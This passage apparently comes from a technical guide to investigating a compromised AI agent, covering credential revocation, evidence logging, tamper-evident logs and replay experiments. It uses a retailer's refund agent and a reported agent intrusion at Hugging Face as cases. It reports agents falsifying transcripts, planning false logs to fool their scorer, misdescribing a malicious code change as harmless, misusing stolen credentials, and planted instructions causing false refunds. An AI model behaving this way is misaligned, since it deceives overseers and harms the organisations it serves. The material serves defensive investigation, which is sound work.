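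1. Issue a second key and store it where the refund agent cannot read it.
2. Move the 11 healthy agents to the new key one at a time, and make a harmless test call from each.
3. Check the provider's log for any program still using the old key.
4. Deactivate the old key, watch for failures, and then delete it.

The new key does no good if the refund agent can read it from the same settings file as the old one. Ideally, the retailer would now issue 11 separate keys. It also has to allow for a period when the old and new keys both exist. According to Tenable, a security company, an AWS user can have at most two access keys at once. If an earlier replacement left an unused second key in place, staff have to delete it before they can issue another, and should first check that nobody uses it.

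Deactivation is useful because staff can reverse it. If a nightly sales report turns out to depend on the old key, they can reactivate that key for a few minutes while they move the report to the new one. They should do this only if they are confident that no unauthorized party has a copy of the old key.

During the overlap the old key still works, and anyone with a copy can use it. Withdrawing it immediately prevents this but leaves the 11 agents unable to make payments until they have the new one. Halting all 200 agents costs $6,000 a minute, an average of $30 each, so halting these 11 costs about $330 a minute. If someone is using a copy to pay false refunds, the retailer loses $800 a minute. Immediate withdrawal is therefore cheaper when the chance of such misuse is above about 41 per cent. The chance is probably lower than that if the quarantine is holding and the provider's records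 show no false refunds. If the records do show them, the responder should withdraw the key immediately.

### Credentials that other organisations control

The retailer can set the lifetime of its own tokens, but its payment provider decides how quickly a revoked provider key stops working. Staff should measure that delay before an incident by revoking a spare key that cannot move money. If the delay is long, they should know what else the provider can do in the meantime, such as setting the account's refund limit to zero or freezing refunds. They also need a contact at the provider who answers at night.

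Zhu and Wang point out that nobody can prove an authority has ended at a service that offers no way to query, block or time out its work. Their method reports such a case as "indeterminate" and never changes that to a success because of a timeout. The retailer should likewise record a supplier's credential as indeterminate until the supplier confirms that it no longer works, and keep checking the account for unexpected activity.

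Customers and employees may also have given the agent access to their accounts. If an employee let the refund agent read her mailbox, the email service keeps a record of her consent. If the mailbox is on a company account, the retailer may be able to withdraw that consent as administrator, but customers have to withdraw consent for their personal accounts themselves. A message asking them to do this will not reach everyone quickly, so the retailer should also revoke their tokens where the service permits and delete its own copies.

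### Testing that the old credential fails

Staff should keep a protected copy of each revoked credential so that they can check that it no longer works. As when testing the quarantine, they send the same harmless request, such as looking up a past refund, with the revoked credential and with a valid one. The request should succeed only with the valid credential.

A server may keep accepting a revoked certificate even after its revocation list is updated. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which describes a system for removing faulty devices from a network, reports that the system's login server read the list only at startup, so it accepted a revoked certificate until someone restarted it. Reloading the server's settings did not help. Because the new list was already in place, only a test with the revoked certificate would have exposed the problem.

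When several servers check credentials, one refused request doesn't show that all of them have stopped accepting the agent's credential. Suppose the retailer has eight gateways, one of which still accepts the revoked credential, and each test goes to a gateway at random. A single test would miss the faulty gateway seven times out of eight, and even 20 tests would miss it about 7 per cent of the time. Testing each gateway directly is much better. Where a provider doesn't allow that, staff can follow Aikido's method, which was to send several requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

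Confirmations from every gateway do not prove that a revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues examined eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored the message was wrong about the other seven. A rule that required a receipt from every gateway still wrongly accepted five. In some of these, calls had gone through, and in others nobody had finished checking. The retailer should therefore also watch the provider's payment records for refunds made with the old credential. It should repeat the tests whenever someone restores an agent from a saved copy, because the copy may contain the old key.

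## Collecting evidence and reconstructing what the agent did

The refund agent is in quarantine and its credentials no longer work. The retailer has to find out which refunds were false, what the agent wrote in the customer notes, and what triggered its behavior. The retailer's only evidence is what its systems recorded at the time and what responders saved during the quarantine.

### What to save

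Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list four things a trace records for each step: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took, and what that action returned. They argue that many failures are visible only in the trace. For example, an agent can misread an instruction at its first step and continue without raising an error until the harm appears dozens of steps later.

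Even a complete list of prompts and tool calls can leave out the cause of an incident. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that critical failures occur when the harness moves text, for example when it saves a note to memory or replaces a long conversation with a summary. In one set of tests they cite, such summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. If the refund agent's harness dropped the rule "one refund per order" when it summarised a conversation, the retailer can discover this only by comparing the summary with the conversation it replaced.

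| What to save | What the retailer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, exactly as the model received them | Whether the refund rules were still in the context |
| Retrieved text, with its source | Which notes and messages the agent had read |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and settings | Whether a recent update changed anything |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Which order each refund was for, and whether the payment succeeded |
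| Policy decisions and approvals | Why the gateway allowed a refund |
| Memory writes, with the text before and after | Which customer notes may be false |
| Identities of the agent, the user and the credential | Whether the agent, a sub-agent or an employee paid |
| Times from synchronised clocks | What happened first |
| One identifier for every step of a task | Which sub-agents' steps belong to the refund agent's task |

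Clocks need to be synchronized before an incident. The refund agent pays ten refunds in 30 seconds, so if the gateway's clock is 30 seconds ahead of the payment provider's, staff who match records by time alone will pair calls with the wrong payments. They may also conclude that the agent read a suspicious note after the first false refund, when it had read the note before.

The times of an agent's actions are hard to reconstruct later if they were not recorded. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's records to examine the July attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts they had gave approximate start and end times for each run but none for individual actions. They had to estimate those times, and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved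 exact times.

Recording all this adds little delay. In Shah and Kathrotia's test software, the median was between 12 and 82 microseconds, depending on the kind of step, and the record of a tool call took 711 bytes on average. If the retailer's 200 agents each make ten tool calls a minute, those records take up about 2 gigabytes a day. Full prompts, at 80 kilobytes each, would add about 230 gigabytes a day, but most of each prompt repeats the one before, so the harness can store each passage once and refer to it afterwards.

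The full text also contains customers' messages and perhaps passwords. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping it in an encrypted or access-controlled store, separate from the short records that point to it. They advise keeping the source of any stored memory for as long as the memory exists. If the retailer deleted all prompts after 30 days, it could not find out why the refund agent wrote a false note six weeks earlier.

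### Shared trace formats

The harness, the gateway and the payment tool may each log in a different format, which makes their records hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats, including conventions for generative AI. Each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, produces a "span", a record of its start time, its end time and the operation that started it. All the spans of one task share a trace identifier.

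Engineers developed this method, called distributed tracing, to follow a request through many services. It works when each service passes the identifier on to the next. Queued jobs and stored notes can break the trace, because another program may act on them days later. The retailer should therefore add the trace identifier to each note and to the label naming the agent behind each job.

Huo and colleagues report that companies have begun to adopt the conventions. Shah and Kathrotia found that the conventions cover times, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but leave out where a passage of text came from, how far to trust it, what a summary dropped, and how many times an agent has used an approval. They compared records in the OpenTelemetry style with their own fuller records on 240 runs, half of which had a planted fault. With the OpenTelemetry-style records, their checks detected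 23 per cent of the faults, traced 11 per cent to the right step, and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the healthy runs. With the fuller records, the checks detected and traced 98 per cent of the faults and raised no false alarms.

These results probably overstate the benefit, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault their records are designed to catch. Their test of removing one group of fields at a time is more useful to the retailer. Without the fields that link each passage to its source, they traced only 48 per cent of faults to the right step, the largest drop for any group. The retailer can keep the OpenTelemetry format, which has room for extra fields, and start by adding the source of each passage.

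### A log in which later changes show

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Each entry in the log stores the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes the amount in entry 150 from $40 to $4, the entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 151. Anyone who recomputes the hashes can see where the chain breaks.

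Someone with full control of the log could recompute every hash from entry 150 onwards and make the chain consistent again. The retailer can detect this by copying the newest hash to a separate system every minute. It can also use the copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, since the shorter chain would still be valid. Only entries from the last minute, including about 20 of the false refunds, remain unprotected.

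A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the refund agent pays through a route that avoids the gateway, the gateway's log has no entry for the payment and no gap to show that one is missing. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge this weakness in their design, and add that an attacker might flood the log with events.

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which showed one command when a different one had run. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The best protection is a second record from the system that received the action, such as a payment provider's ledger.

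Evidence is also more reliable if staff copy it early. When OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator rights over the server that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but cannot rule it out. They could have checked the older messages if staff had hashed them before agents gained those rights and stored the hashes elsewhere.

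### Working back from the effects

1. List every change in the systems the agent could reach, including payments, notes, messages and files.
2. Find the tool call that made each change.
3. Find the text in the agent's context that led to the call, and trace that text to its source.
4. Mark each event as confirmed, inferred or unknown.

It would be easier to start from the agent's trace, but staff would then find only what the trace contains.

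For example, a retailer's refund agent might issue a $40 refund to a customer who didn't ask for one. The gateway's log shows the call, and the prompt just before it includes a note that the retailer owes her money. The memory records show that the agent wrote this note six days earlier, after reading an email from outside the company. The email is the likely source of the note, so the retailer can search for other notes the agent wrote after reading it.

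An event is confirmed when records from two independent systems agree on it, such as the provider's ledger and the gateway's log. A sales report that copies its figures from the ledger does not count as a second record. An event is inferred when staff have only one record of it or deduce it from other events. It is unknown when the records conflict or are missing.

Most findings from the third step are inferred. The prompt may have contained 50 notes, and a note that was there before the call didn't necessarily cause it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures among groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step only 14 per cent of the time. To test whether a particular note caused the call, investigators can run the agent again without it.

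### Four refunds missing from the trace

Suppose the refund agent ran for 15 minutes before the gateway blocked it. Staff exclude the payments in the provider's ledger for that period that match genuine requests. That leaves 300 refunds, worth $12,000, but the agent's trace contains only 296 successful calls for false refunds.

Staff should match each payment to a call by its idempotency key, because comparing only the totals can undercount the unexplained payments. If three of the 296 calls never produced a payment, seven payments would be unexplained instead of four. Here all 296 calls match, which leaves four payments unexplained. Staff first check that the trace has no missing entries and that the four payments do not belong to another agent. They then look for the four in the gateway's log.

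| Payments | What staff find | Status | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Calls from a sub-agent that had started a trace of its own | Confirmed | Search for everything else in that trace |
| One | A call from the scheduler, for a job labelled with the refund agent's name | Confirmed | Search for other jobs with that label |
| One | No call at all | Unknown | Look for a route around the gateway or a copied key |

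The fourth payment is only $40, but it means something can pay refunds without passing through the gateway. The retailer should treat the incident as still open, replace its provider key if it has not already, and search the ledger for earlier payments that also have no call.

Wijk and colleagues did a similar check on the agents' message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. But many transcripts were incomplete, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

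The retailer could check a sample of its customer notes. If staff pick 100 at random and find the source of every one, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all the notes lack a source. They should match every payment entry, because a sample could easily miss the one refund that bypassed the gateway.

### Actions logged under a person's name

An agent that uses an employee's login appears in the log as that employee. OpenAI reports that its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. In a log that records only the account, requests the agents made with those credentials would appear to come from the users.

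Suppose the retailer's ledger shows that an employee approved 30 of the false refunds. Staff can check whether the requests came from her computer or the agent's machine, whether she was on shift, and whether the gateway recorded matching calls from the agent. Approvals three seconds apart suggest software, but she could have been running her own script. Unless the gateway's log shows who or what made the approvals, staff should mark the agent's role as inferred and should not blame or clear her based only on the name in the ledger.

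The log may also show several approvals when a person gave only one. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which an agent that retried or resumed after a crash carried out a single approved action several times. If the employee approved one refund and the agent paid it five times, the log may list her as the approver of all five. The retailer can only tell the approved refund from the repeats if each approval has its own number and the system counts how often an agent uses it.

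### The agent's own account

Investigators can ask the refund agent why it paid the refunds, or read the reasoning it wrote before each call. The model generates both the answer and the reasoning, and either can be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

The July transcripts contain both mistakes and deception. The agent that started the message board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, although its own messages had apparently inspired them. Another agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless. Others considered writing false logs to fool the program they expected to score their work.

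Still, reasoning can be valuable evidence. The same agents wrote out their plans to falsify transcripts and seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One agent speculated that its thoughts might not be logged. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might be less open.

The retailer should check each statement the agent makes about its actions. If the refund agent's reasoning cites a refund request in message 4411, staff need to confirm that the message exists, that it was in the context before the call, and that it contains that request. If the message doesn't mention a refund, the explanation is false and the cause is still unknown. Staff should question a copy of the agent, because each question adds text to the context they are trying to preserve. They should also avoid suggesting an answer, since a model asked whether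 a planted instruction was to blame may agree even if it wasn't.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack

Hugging Face had to investigate agents that it did not control. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software used a language model to sort security alerts, and connecting several of these alerts exposed the intrusion. The agents' recorded activity began on 9 July, but the company did not cut off their access until the 13th. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security systems had produced signals, but Hugging Face failed to raise their priority and combine them while the attack was under way. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

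While stopping the attack, the investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company describing how it matched the commands in those logs to records from its own servers. Checking an agent's logs against other records is good practice because the logs can be wrong. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI-driven attack.

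The final reconstruction, replayed on screen in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), contains only the 17,613 actions that the company could recover, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. noze identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

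The agents had encoded their traffic, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding it. A team that used the plain search to decide which credentials to revoke would have missed the other three quarters.

When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible or whether customers' data had been affected. By 27 July it had established that the agents had reached only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with the test they were taking. The agents had also read an internal database, but network records ruled out bulk copying. They had gained the ability to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

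Some questions could be answered only with OpenAI's records. The July timeline refers to "the agent", although about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did, but the company could only infer why, and it believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions. After examining the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

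What is known about the extent of the damage still comes largely from the two companies' accounts. noze noted in July that no independent forensic report had confirmed Hugging Face's findings. The later investigation by Wijk and colleagues was independent, but its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 worth of model time and say the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. They also say their analysis agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to say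 that a code change described as harmless was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The choice of model added another risk, because the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed.

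The retailer can avoid much of this risk by using AI only where it needs to. An ordinary program can match 300 payments to 296 calls and give the same answer every time. AI is more useful for reading thousands of customer notes to find those that might have misled the agent. A model from a different supplier is less likely to share the refund agent's faults. Each finding should cite the log entries that support it, so a program can check that they exist and a person can read them. If 5 per cent of the findings are wrong, a person who checks 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Staff can also plant a few false notes in a copy of the data and count how many the analysis agent finds.

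Evidence can contain text that manipulates the agent analyzing it. Shah and Kathrotia cite attacks in which outsiders planted misleading text in monitoring data, which led the agents that read it to harm the systems they managed. If a planted instruction caused the false refunds, it is probably in the refund agent's trace, and the analysis agent will read it too. The analysis agent should therefore work on a read-only copy of the evidence, with no payment tool and no access to outside networks.

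Hugging Face advises organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Wijk and colleagues also encountered safety filters at first, but OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Few investigators can expect that from a supplier. The retailer's evidence is mostly refund requests, so a commercial model may accept it. Staff can check this in a drill by submitting a trace that contains a planted instruction and a fake stolen key. If the model refuses, the retailer needs one it can run on its own machines, even if it is weaker.

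## Replaying a run to find the cause

To test their suspicion that a customer note caused the false refunds, the retailer's staff have to run the refund agent again. Engineers call this replay, but they also use the word for two simpler activities, which they do to answer different questions.

| Activity | What runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping through the trace | Nothing; someone reads the record in order | What did the agent do, and what had it read by then? |
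| Re-executing the harness | The harness, with recorded model and tool responses | Did the software around the model handle those responses correctly? |
| Running the model afresh | The model and the harness, from a chosen point, usually with something changed | Would the agent have acted differently? |

Suppose the later prompts lack the retailer's rule "one refund per order". Stepping through the trace shows when the rule disappeared. Re-executing the harness can show whether a bug cut the rule or the model left it out when it summarised the conversation. Only a fresh run of the model with the rule restored can show whether the rule would have prevented the refunds.

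### Recording every input that can vary

Record and replay is a way of debugging distributed systems, where a fault may depend on the exact moment a message arrives and never appear again. While the program runs, a recorder saves every input that could differ next time, such as clock readings, random numbers and network messages. The program always does the same thing with the same inputs, so feeding it the saved ones reproduces the run. The method fails if the recorder misses an input that affects what the program does.

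An agent's harness is an ordinary program, so the method can work for it. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a system for groups of agents called SymTrace, which works in four steps:

1. During the original run, it records each request that the harness sends to a model or tool, and each response.
2. For the replay, it restarts the harness with the same task, starting state and settings.
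3. It compares each new request with the recorded one. If they match, it returns the recorded response. If they don't, it stops.
4. At a chosen point, it makes a change and lets the model and tools respond live from then on.

The model is the least predictable part of an agent, but it can't make the replay diverge before the chosen point because SymTrace doesn't call it there. Overlooked inputs are a bigger risk. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved copies of 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Every copy had the same hash as its original state, but runs started from the copies diverged from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the copies omitted the current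 position in the stream of random numbers. When they saved that position too, the runs from all 24 states matched the original.

The retailer has to check a replay against the original run. Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the fault, because they all diverged from the original in the same way.

How strict that check should be depends on what staff want to do next. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original run's printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the printed text, such as a login token's expiry time. When only database changes and test results were compared, 66 replays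 matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

But even a replay that passes every check can be a poor starting point for an experiment. In one run, the agent logged in 20 times. Two replays of that run passed, although one produced 20 different tokens and the other produced the same token each time. When Liu and Lu added a logout step, later requests using the first token succeeded in one replay and failed in the other.

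Some inputs can't be replayed. *Proof of Execution* (2026) divides an agent's dependencies into those that replay directly, those that replay from a saved copy, and those that nobody captured. The retailer's refund calculation would replay directly, and its customer notes would replay from a saved copy. The payment provider computes a new fraud score for each request, so that score would be lost unless the gateway recorded it. The retailer can sort its tools this way before an incident.

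The harness must also be written to support replay. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) prohibits harness code from reading the clock or generating random numbers directly. A strict replay stops at the first event that differs from the log, which exposes code that breaks this rule. A permissive replay makes a new model call whenever a prompt has changed, so staff need to check which answers are recorded and which are new.

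Recorded calls can also be used to test a new gateway rule. *Faramesh* (2026) describes re-evaluating an agent's past requests under a different policy without running the agent or its tools. The retailer could run the 296 recorded calls for false refunds through a rule that allows one refund per order, then count how many the rule refuses. The count would not show what the agent would have tried after the first refusal.

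### Why hosted models give different answers

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but on hosted services it often doesn't.

One reason a replay can differ from the original run is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the rounded total to 101. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may then be different. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl,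 Mandl and Häusl, 2026) lists batching and numerical effects among the causes.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, adds that some current models may not accept a temperature setting. Shah ran one model locally, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, and it replayed exactly. But *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee that a run will repeat, on either a remote service or a local machine.

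The effect on whole runs can be large. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Live websites can also add variation. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered the first time.

Shah proposes reporting how often a replay's actions match the recorded ones, since differences in wording need not matter if the agent takes the same actions. Staff would give the refund agent's model the recorded prompt at each step and check whether it chooses the same tool and order number. If it does so in 196 of 200 steps, the match rate is 98 per cent. But if the agent ran freely for 50 steps, with a 98 per cent chance of matching each one, it would follow the whole recorded path only about 36 per cent of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah gives no measured match rate, and they found none in the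 other replay methods they reviewed.

### Running the agent without the note

Record and replay can't show how the model would have responded if staff had changed something, because that response was never recorded. To find out, staff have to use counterfactual replay, in which they make the change and run the model live many times, since its answers vary.

The retailer's staff restore the state from just before the refund agent first read the note, because in any later state the agent's own messages might already mention it. They run the agent 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, and count a run as a failure if the agent pays a refund that nobody requested. The agent fails in 17 of the runs with the note and in one of the runs without it.

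Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the note had no effect, the 18 failures among 40 runs would be concentrated this heavily in the runs with the note about once in five million experiments. The failure rates are less certain because each is based on only 20 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 64 to 95 per cent with the note and 1 to 24 per cent without it.

Staff need the runs with the note as well as those without it, because otherwise they could not tell whether removing the note helped or the agent simply did better on another attempt. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often another attempt succeeds without any fix, using a simulated back office of an online retailer where agents handle refunds, cancellations and stock. When they restored failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action unchanged, the agent succeeded 27.7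 per cent of the time.

The retailer's result supports only the claim that the note makes false refunds much more likely for this model version, starting point and test environment. The note may not have been the only cause, since one run failed without it, and a gateway that refused refunds without a matching request could have prevented the other failures. Some of the 300 false refunds may have gone to customers whose records contain no such note. The experiment also doesn't show that the outside email led the agent to write the note. Testing this requires a second experiment that starts before the agent read the email.

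Removing the note also shortens the prompt, which could affect the model. Staff can check this by replacing the note with a harmless one of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this control and three other changes to an agent's history: correcting an error, inserting one, and attributing the same text to a different source. Changing the source would be especially useful to the retailer. If the agent obeys the text when the harness labels it as the retailer's own record but ignores it when the harness labels it as a customer's email, the retailer should change how it labels text.

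When staff alter the history for a replay, they also have to make the state of the world match it. If the note had already led the agent to record in a customer's account that the customer was owed $40, staff would have to restore the account as well as remove the note. Otherwise the false debt would remain, and the agent might pay it anyway.

The method can also test what an agent believed about its situation. Anthropic used it after Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, although the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer and ran the model again.

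### Finding the step where the run went wrong

When staff don't suspect a particular step, they must test the steps of the run one after another. Shah's Causal Agent Replay is a tool for this. In one of its examples, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, makes the payment and writes a confirmation. The payment does the harm, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier.

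The tool can change a step by having the model make the decision again, forcing a particular action, replacing the result of a tool call, editing the history, or switching to another model. It then runs the agent forward repeatedly and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

When an agent repeats an early decision, it also makes every later decision again. Suppose the refund agent looks up an address at step 3 and decides to pay at step 8. If it repeats step 3, it also decides again at step 8 and may not pay this time, so the address lookup appears to matter even if it doesn't. To avoid this error, Shah blames the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome.

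Another problem arises when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose the refund agent issues a false refund only if it has read the planted note and a summary has dropped the "one refund per order" rule. Correcting either mistake prevents the refund, so each appears fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200 per cent. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the others. In a test where two of three steps had to go wrong together, the method gave those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third a value of about zero. The total was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

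That test used an artificial model with a known cause, as did all of Shah's validation. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on real coding agents. They took 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved, restarted the agent from many points in each run, and looked for the step where its chance of success fell most. They needed 331 restarts per failed run on average. They could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they attempted, mainly because the others printed values that changed each time.

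### Asking a model to read the trace

Having a language model read the trace and name the step that caused the failure, known as failure attribution, takes far fewer resources than replaying the run. Early methods named the right step in 14 per cent of cases, and newer ones do better. *FALAT* (2026), which searches a trace by following the links between its steps, reached 46.0 per cent on traces from automatically generated agent systems and 29.1 per cent on those from hand-built ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on longer runs. The best found the first mistake in 26.8 per cent of software runs and 32.3 per cent of computer-use runs.

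These figures measure agreement with people's labels, which may not identify causes. Shen and colleagues asked four models to name the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. Only seven of the 188 answers matched the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. The researchers also measured 95 of the steps the models named, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at five of ten measured steps. A step that looks like a mistake may be harmless because the agent would have recovered from it or the run was already lost.

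High scores can also be misleading, because in some test sets a simple rule based on a step's position usually finds the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one set, choosing the last step with any written reasoning identified the planted error 99.7 per cent of the time. Canale and Soulis cite an audit of other sets in which always naming the final step was right between 67 and 96 per cent of the time.

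Canale and Soulis test a diagnosis by whether acting on it makes the failed run succeed, so they need no labels. A model reads the run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the exact state before that step, make the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times. To account for lucky successes, they subtract the agent's success rate when the original action is repeated instead. On 62 failures that the agents made consistently, the highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

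This is strong evidence that models can find useful repairs, but a repair need not reveal the original cause. In one of Luan and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but it never obtained the weather records. In a complete rerun, the agent still lacked the records but passed by guessing the accepted answer, 30 per cent, from general patterns.

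Luan and colleagues compared complete reruns with targeted changes on 536 failures. Up to three complete reruns fixed 6.90 per cent of the failures. SymTrace, which restores the run to a suspicious step and tells the agent what seemed wrong, fixed 20.15 per cent in one attempt. A single attempt at a random step, without that advice, fixed 3.73 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how much of SymTrace's improvement came from choosing the right step and how much came from the advice.

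SymTrace also made failures easier to reproduce. A complete rerun produced the same failure 67.97 per cent of the time, and replaying the run up to the faulty step raised this to 80.78 per cent. Most of those replays reused only two or three recorded events. Replays that reused nine or more raised the rate by about 26 percentage points, so the method should help most with long runs.

The retailer can reasonably have a model read the trace and list possible causes. Staff should test a possible cause by replay before they base a permanent fix on it.

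### Choosing which events to test

Testing every step of a long trace is expensive. Suppose the refund agent's trace has 200 steps, and staff change each step and rerun the agent 20 times from there to the point where the original run ended. That takes about 400,000 model calls, which would cost $8,000 at two cents each. A 400-step trace would cost about $32,000, because there are twice as many steps to test and each rerun is twice as long on average.

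Recorded responses reduce the number of new model calls a replay needs. In Nakajima's system, a change at step 150 of a 200-step run requires new calls only from that step onwards.

Staff can reduce the number of runs much further by testing fewer points. If the agent's chance of success drops sharply at a single step, they can test the middle of the trace, discard the half without the drop, and repeat. This finds one step among 200 in about eight rounds, or 160 runs. Shen and colleagues use a version of this search, but they also found failures that built up over several steps, which a halving search can miss.

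Investigators can also predict which events are worth testing. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a program to rank the events in a trace by how much they would matter in a replay. It uses 13 features of each event, such as how it connects to other events and whether its content stays in memory, and needs no model calls. On families of traces it had not seen in training, it scored 0.93 for including the decisive events in its first five choices, compared with 0.73 for an earlier version that added up weighted features.

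With a shortlist of five, the retailer would need 100 runs with a change and 20 without. But the predictor was trained on replays that always came out the same way, and most of its traces were adapted from question-answering, summarising and coding datasets. When Cha and colleagues applied the same approach to failures that people had labelled, its top-ranked step matched the labelled one in 37 per cent of traces from generated systems and 24 per cent of those from hand-built ones. A real incident may therefore need a longer list. Staff should also add anything they already suspect, such as the customer note.

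### Keeping a replay from doing harm

Replaying a harmful run can repeat the harm. If investigators replayed the 17 failing runs with the live payment tool for five minutes each, at 20 refunds a minute, the runs would pay out $68,000. Some software makes this mistake easy to make. Dreadnode's documentation for one tool lists four ways to repeat part of an agent's run, and two of them execute tools.

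As in a dry run, staff should replace every tool that can change something with a harmless substitute. Each substitute's description should match the real tool's, because tool descriptions affect what the model does. Huo and colleagues call for reusable substitutes that reproduce this effect, and say that current testing frameworks give limited support for replaying failures.

The replay should run without live credentials, so staff need to replace any in the saved copy with dummy ones. They should also cut the copy off from outside networks, as Liu and Lu did in their main tests.

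Recorded responses are not enough if the agent makes a request that it didn't make in the original run. Without the note, for example, it may look up a different order. *Replayable Financial Agents* says an experiment needs a rule for such requests. Discarding runs that contain them could bias the result, since these runs are probably more common without the note. It is better to answer from a saved copy of the database, provided that staff reset the copy before each run. Otherwise a note that the agent wrote in one run could influence the next.

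### Withdrawn models and agents that notice a test

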